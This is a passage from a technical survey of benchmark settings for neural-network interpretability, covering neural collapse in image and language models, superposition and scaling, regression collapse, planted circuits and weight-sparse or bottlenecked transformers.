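Fitting a limited set of examples can also change what a network's directions represent. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues used training sets of different sizes to train the toy model that compresses and reconstructs features. The model compressed 10,000 features, each active on 0.1% of inputs, into two dimensions. They scaled every example to length one.

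With a small training set, the feature directions looked randomly scattered, but the activation vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had represented whole examples as directions instead of features. With a very large training set, it stored five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new data rose before it fell.

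The polygon works because only one example is present at a time. Such sparse examples rarely share an active feature, so they are nearly at right angles as inputs. For T examples exactly at right angles, a negative offset can silence all the wrong ones if the squared length of each activation vector is

1/(1 − cos(360°/T))

For five examples this is 1.45, the same as for the pentagon of features, and for 100 examples it is about 507. In principle any number of examples fits into two dimensions, but fitting more of them requires longer vectors and more precise computation. Many mutually exclusive classes can fit in a plane for the same reason, so finding them there is weak evidence about features that occur together.

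Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but the change to general features came at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. When he varied the sparsity, the change came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay did not affect when it came. He also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network represented that example at one corner of the pentagon, with four ordinary features at the others.

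A collapsed classifier trains on a fixed set of images for hundreds of epochs, long after it has stopped making mistakes on them, so it could memorise some of them. Individual images can't have their own directions at the collapsed layer, because thousands of them share a point. Earlier layers could still memorise images, especially those that are wrongly labelled or have features that appear in only a few pictures. A researcher looking for circuits in those layers could find a detector for one training image and mistake it for part of how the network recognises a 7.

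Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary image classifiers. Henighan and colleagues call their explanation of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. But researchers can check each direction they find by running the network on images it has not seen. The direction should respond to many of these images if it represents a general feature, and to almost none if it represents a single training image.

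## Do language models collapse, and what other simple test cases are there?

Nearly all the collapsed networks above classify images. A language model is also a classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. At each position in a text, it computes an activation vector h from the text so far and uses it to predict the next token. If these classes collapsed, researchers could check their tools against a known answer in the kind of network they most want to understand.

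### Why text is a poor fit

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers usually see collapse. Language modelling breaks all of them:

- **At most d + 1 classes.** GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than either model has dimensions.
- **Equally common classes.** In TinyStories, a collection of simple artificial children's stories, a token appears 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000.
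- **Similar inputs have the same label.** More than half of these stories begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma.
- **Training continues past zero error.** Most language models go through their data a few times at most and stop long before this point.

The third condition is the hardest to get around. A model computes the same h whenever it reads the same words, so the vector for "Once upon a time" belongs to the comma's class and to at least one other. Those classes therefore can't shrink to separate points, and the loss can't reach zero. The best possible prediction gives the comma a probability of 0.75, which leaves an average loss of at least 0.56 on that token.

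Long contexts are less ambiguous in this strict sense. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out that a long passage almost never appears twice in the training data with different continuations. A model with a long context is therefore trained mostly on inputs that have one label each, as an image classifier is.

### What happens as models grow

Wu and Papyan trained transformers of 30 sizes on TinyStories, from 64 to 1,024 dimensions wide and 1 to 12 layers deep. The largest had 205 million parameters. Each of the 29,233 different tokens in the stories was a class. They trained for 1, 3 or 10 passes through the data, with weak or strong weight decay, and measured collapse at the last hidden layer.

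They also trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. This let them check whether collapse goes with lower loss on new text even when size and training time are fixed. The last column shows how much of the variation in that loss each measure accounts for.

| Property | In larger or longer-trained models | R² with loss, 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: classes shrink | improves, more with width than depth | 0.19 |
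| NC2: means have equal lengths | improves | 0.03 |
| NC2: means are equally far apart in angle | average overlap falls, but pairs differ more | 0.22 |
| Means spread evenly over a sphere | improves steadily | 0.49 |
| NC3: weights align with means | little change | 0.32 |
| NC4: nearest mean gives the model's answer | improves | 0.49 |

All the correlations except the second were statistically significant. Here, an even spread of vectors replaces the simplex frame, because 29,233 vectors can't form one in 1,024 dimensions. Stronger weight decay brought the models closer to collapse, but none collapsed fully.

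The NC1 measure depends on the scale of the activations. For each pair of classes, Wu and Papyan divided the average variance within the two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means. Doubling every activation multiplies the variance by 4 and the fourth power of the distance by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter although the geometry is the same. They also found that class means get longer in wider and longer-trained models, so some of the apparent shrinking may be a change of scale.

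### Most of the variation stays within classes

Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that a measure of this kind produced a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of the work. The new version uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale. Abrahao took 14 public models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, grouped the activation vectors in the second-to-last layer by the token that actually came next, and sorted those tokens into ten categories by clustering the mean vectors of the groups.

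| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

The first row is the within-class share of variance. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues counted an image classifier's layer as collapsed when this share was below about 20%, and these language models are far above that threshold. The shares showed no consistent trend with size.

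Abrahao also shows that the average cosine between class means, a common piece of evidence for a simplex frame, is worthless as evidence. If C vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(C − 1), however they are arranged. For example, two classes might have the mean (1, 0) and two others (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, exactly as in a simplex frame for four classes. But the four classes have only two distinct means, which only the spread of the cosines can reveal.

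Why does so much variation remain? Abrahao's answer is that it stores information about the context. The argument starts with a category of just two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let q be the probability that the model gives "he" when one of the two comes next, with average q̄, and let I be the information that the context gives about the choice. If the output weights of the two tokens differ by a vector no longer than R, the spread D of the activation vectors in this category satisfies

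D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Because the output layer is linear, the two tokens' probabilities can change between contexts only if h changes along the difference between their weights. When the tokens are equally likely overall and the context always determines which one comes next, I is ln 2 and D must be at least 2.8/R².

The theorem rules out the collapse of categories but not of single tokens, which is less than the paper's title suggests. D is the spread of the whole category. If every "he" context had one activation vector and every "she" context had another, both tokens would have collapsed completely, but the distance between the two vectors could account for all of D. Abrahao also mentions a more direct explanation for the large spread within single tokens, which is that h has to set the probability of every token. Two contexts that both continue with "dog" may differ in how likely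 "cat" was.

### Categories that come and go

Zhao and colleagues studied the same question in artificial languages, where they could meet the usual conditions for collapse. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs named a shade of red or blue and a kind of circle, square, triangle or star. The model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels didn't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

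In small transformers, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar activation vectors after 30 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the classes had moved towards a simplex frame. In two more complicated languages, some of the structure was still visible at the end of training.

Real language models don't seem to simply stop at the early stage, though they might be expected to because they see mostly fresh text. In Abrahao's measurements on saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose from about 3% to between 15% and 21% in the first few hundred training steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of six model sizes, it later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, followed a similar path. The loss kept falling throughout, so the models sometimes improved while becoming less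 collapsed.

The architecture may also matter. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that a change to the attention heads seems to bring language models closer to collapse, though probably not to full collapse.

### The output layer, where tokens must overlap

Research on collapse and research on superposition overlap at a language model's output layer. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so the rows of the layer's weight matrix can't all be at right angles or form a simplex frame. Softmax codes describe the best arrangement when all classes are equally common, but some tokens are more common than others. Wu and Papyan remark in a footnote that one might call a model with more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions "in superposition".

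Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use this overlap to explain a well-known regularity: the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow. They start from the toy model that compresses and reconstructs features, and make some features more frequent than others. The i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. There are two extreme cases:

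- **Little superposition.** The network stores the d most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which falls as 1/d^(α−1) if α is above 1 and n is much larger than d.
- **Strong superposition.** The network gives every feature a direction, and its loss comes from interference. When n is much larger than d, the smallest possible average squared overlap is close to 1/d, so the loss also falls as 1/d.

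With α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by about 13% in the first case and by half in the second. In the trained toy models, the 1/d rule held for many frequency distributions. When a few features were much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/d.

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They examined the output layers of four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the models' losses with

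loss = A/d^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that extra width can't remove, such as real uncertainty about the next word. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

The match is suggestive, but it could have other causes. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so the first measurement doesn't show that training arranged the rows well. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues did not study the loss from the layers in between. They argue that if this loss shrinks at a similar rate, the exponent would still be about 1. In the toy model, they had to produce strong superposition artificially, by adding a term that pushes every direction towards length one. Language models have no such term, and the paper doesn't explain why they would end up in the same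 state.

Above all, the output layer is the only one they measured, so the result gives no count of the features in a middle layer.

### Collapse without classes

Networks that predict numbers instead of classes, a task called regression, have no class means for their activations to shrink to. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) replace the class means with a subspace that has t dimensions, one for each number the network predicts. For a network that predicts a car's speed and steering angle, t is 2.

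Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, and let the columns of U be the t directions along which the activations vary most. The four regularities then become:

1. Almost no variance lies outside these t directions, so 1 − Tr(UᵀΣU)/Tr(Σ) is close to zero.
2. The activations vary within the subspace in the same pattern as the targets, apart from rotation and scale.
3. The next weight matrix reads mainly from this subspace.
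4. A linear map from the layer predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

Rangamani and Unal found all four in several layers before the output. They trained eight-layer plain networks to control simulated robots, a ResNet-18 on the driving task, and a ResNet-34 to estimate people's ages from photographs. Weight decay was necessary for this kind of collapse. When the targets were redundant, the collapsed layers used only as many dimensions as the targets needed.

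In a collapsed regression layer with one target, such as age, the activations lie close to a line rather than at a few points, and the position along the line gives the age. Regression with two targets is a useful addition to collapsed classifiers because both targets can vary at once, whereas a classifier shows only one class at a time. But the collapsed layers have far more dimensions than targets, so they can represent the targets without superposition.

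### Planted circuits

Another way to get a known answer is to train it into the network. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers that contain known circuits. To make one, researchers first write down the intended method as a small graph and assign each step to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head. Training then combines three goals:

- The network must give the right answers.
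- If researchers patch an assigned component with its activation from another input, the output must change exactly as it would in the graph.
- If they patch a component with no assigned step, the output must stay the same.

Suppose a network's task is to add three numbers, and one head should hold the sum of the first two. For the input 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 9. If researchers patch in that head's activation from the input 10, 20, 5, the network must output 30 + 4 = 34.

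On these networks, the automatic search method ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than Subnetwork Probing did. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of a faster gradient-based method.

The known answer covers whole heads and MLP blocks but not the directions inside them, so it can't yet show whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. As a step toward such a test, Evan and Garriga-Alonso tried training several circuits to share one MLP block. They hoped its neurons would become polysemantic, but did not get to test whether they had.

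### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also restrict a network so that it has to learn something simple. Barez and colleagues call these methods interpretability by design, and distinguish networks with sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

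One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. To determine whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

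Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The researchers chose the three circuits they worked out by hand because those circuits looked simple.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) restricts the activations instead. Before each MLP block, the model replaces the activation vector with a combination of a few directions from a very large fixed list. The model computes each direction from its number in the list using a simple formula, so it doesn't have to store the list. No two directions have a dot product above 2/√d + 1/d, which is about 0.06 when d, the number of dimensions, is 1,024.

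The trained versions had about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger ones took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. In three standard circuit tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to these built-in features than to the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model. The built-in features also showed almost no absorption. But descriptions written by a language model predicted their activity less well, with a score of 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two types of autoencoder. The attention heads still read ordinary activation vectors, so part of the computation bypasses the bottleneck.

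### How the test cases compare

| Test case | Known answer | Ordinary training | Several features active at once | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed classifier, late layers | yes, for training images | yes | no, one class per image | standard image classifiers |
| Collapsed regression network, late layers | yes, the targets | yes | yes, but no more than there are targets | up to 34 layers |
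| Toy model of superposition | yes | no, usually artificial data | yes | one hidden layer, up to 10,000 features |
| Planted circuits | yes, for whole components | no, extra goals impose the circuit | possibly, but nobody chose the features | small transformers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | no, but some circuits are small enough to check by hand | partly, real code but few weights | yes | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
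| Transformer with sparse bottlenecks | directions yes, meanings no | partly, real text but restricted activations | yes | up to 1.3 billion parameters |

No test case in the table has every property. Only the two kinds of collapsed network combine a known answer with ordinary training, and neither has more features than dimensions. The toy model has more features than dimensions, but researchers choose those features. Each test leaves out a different difficulty, so a tool should have to pass several of them.

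The bottleneck model may be useful for testing sparse autoencoders, though its designers did not build it for that. The input to each MLP block is a sparse combination of overlapping directions, all of which are known. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on these inputs and count how many of the true directions it finds. This would avoid the assumption of independent features that weakens many artificial tests, because the network would have learned from real text which directions to use together.
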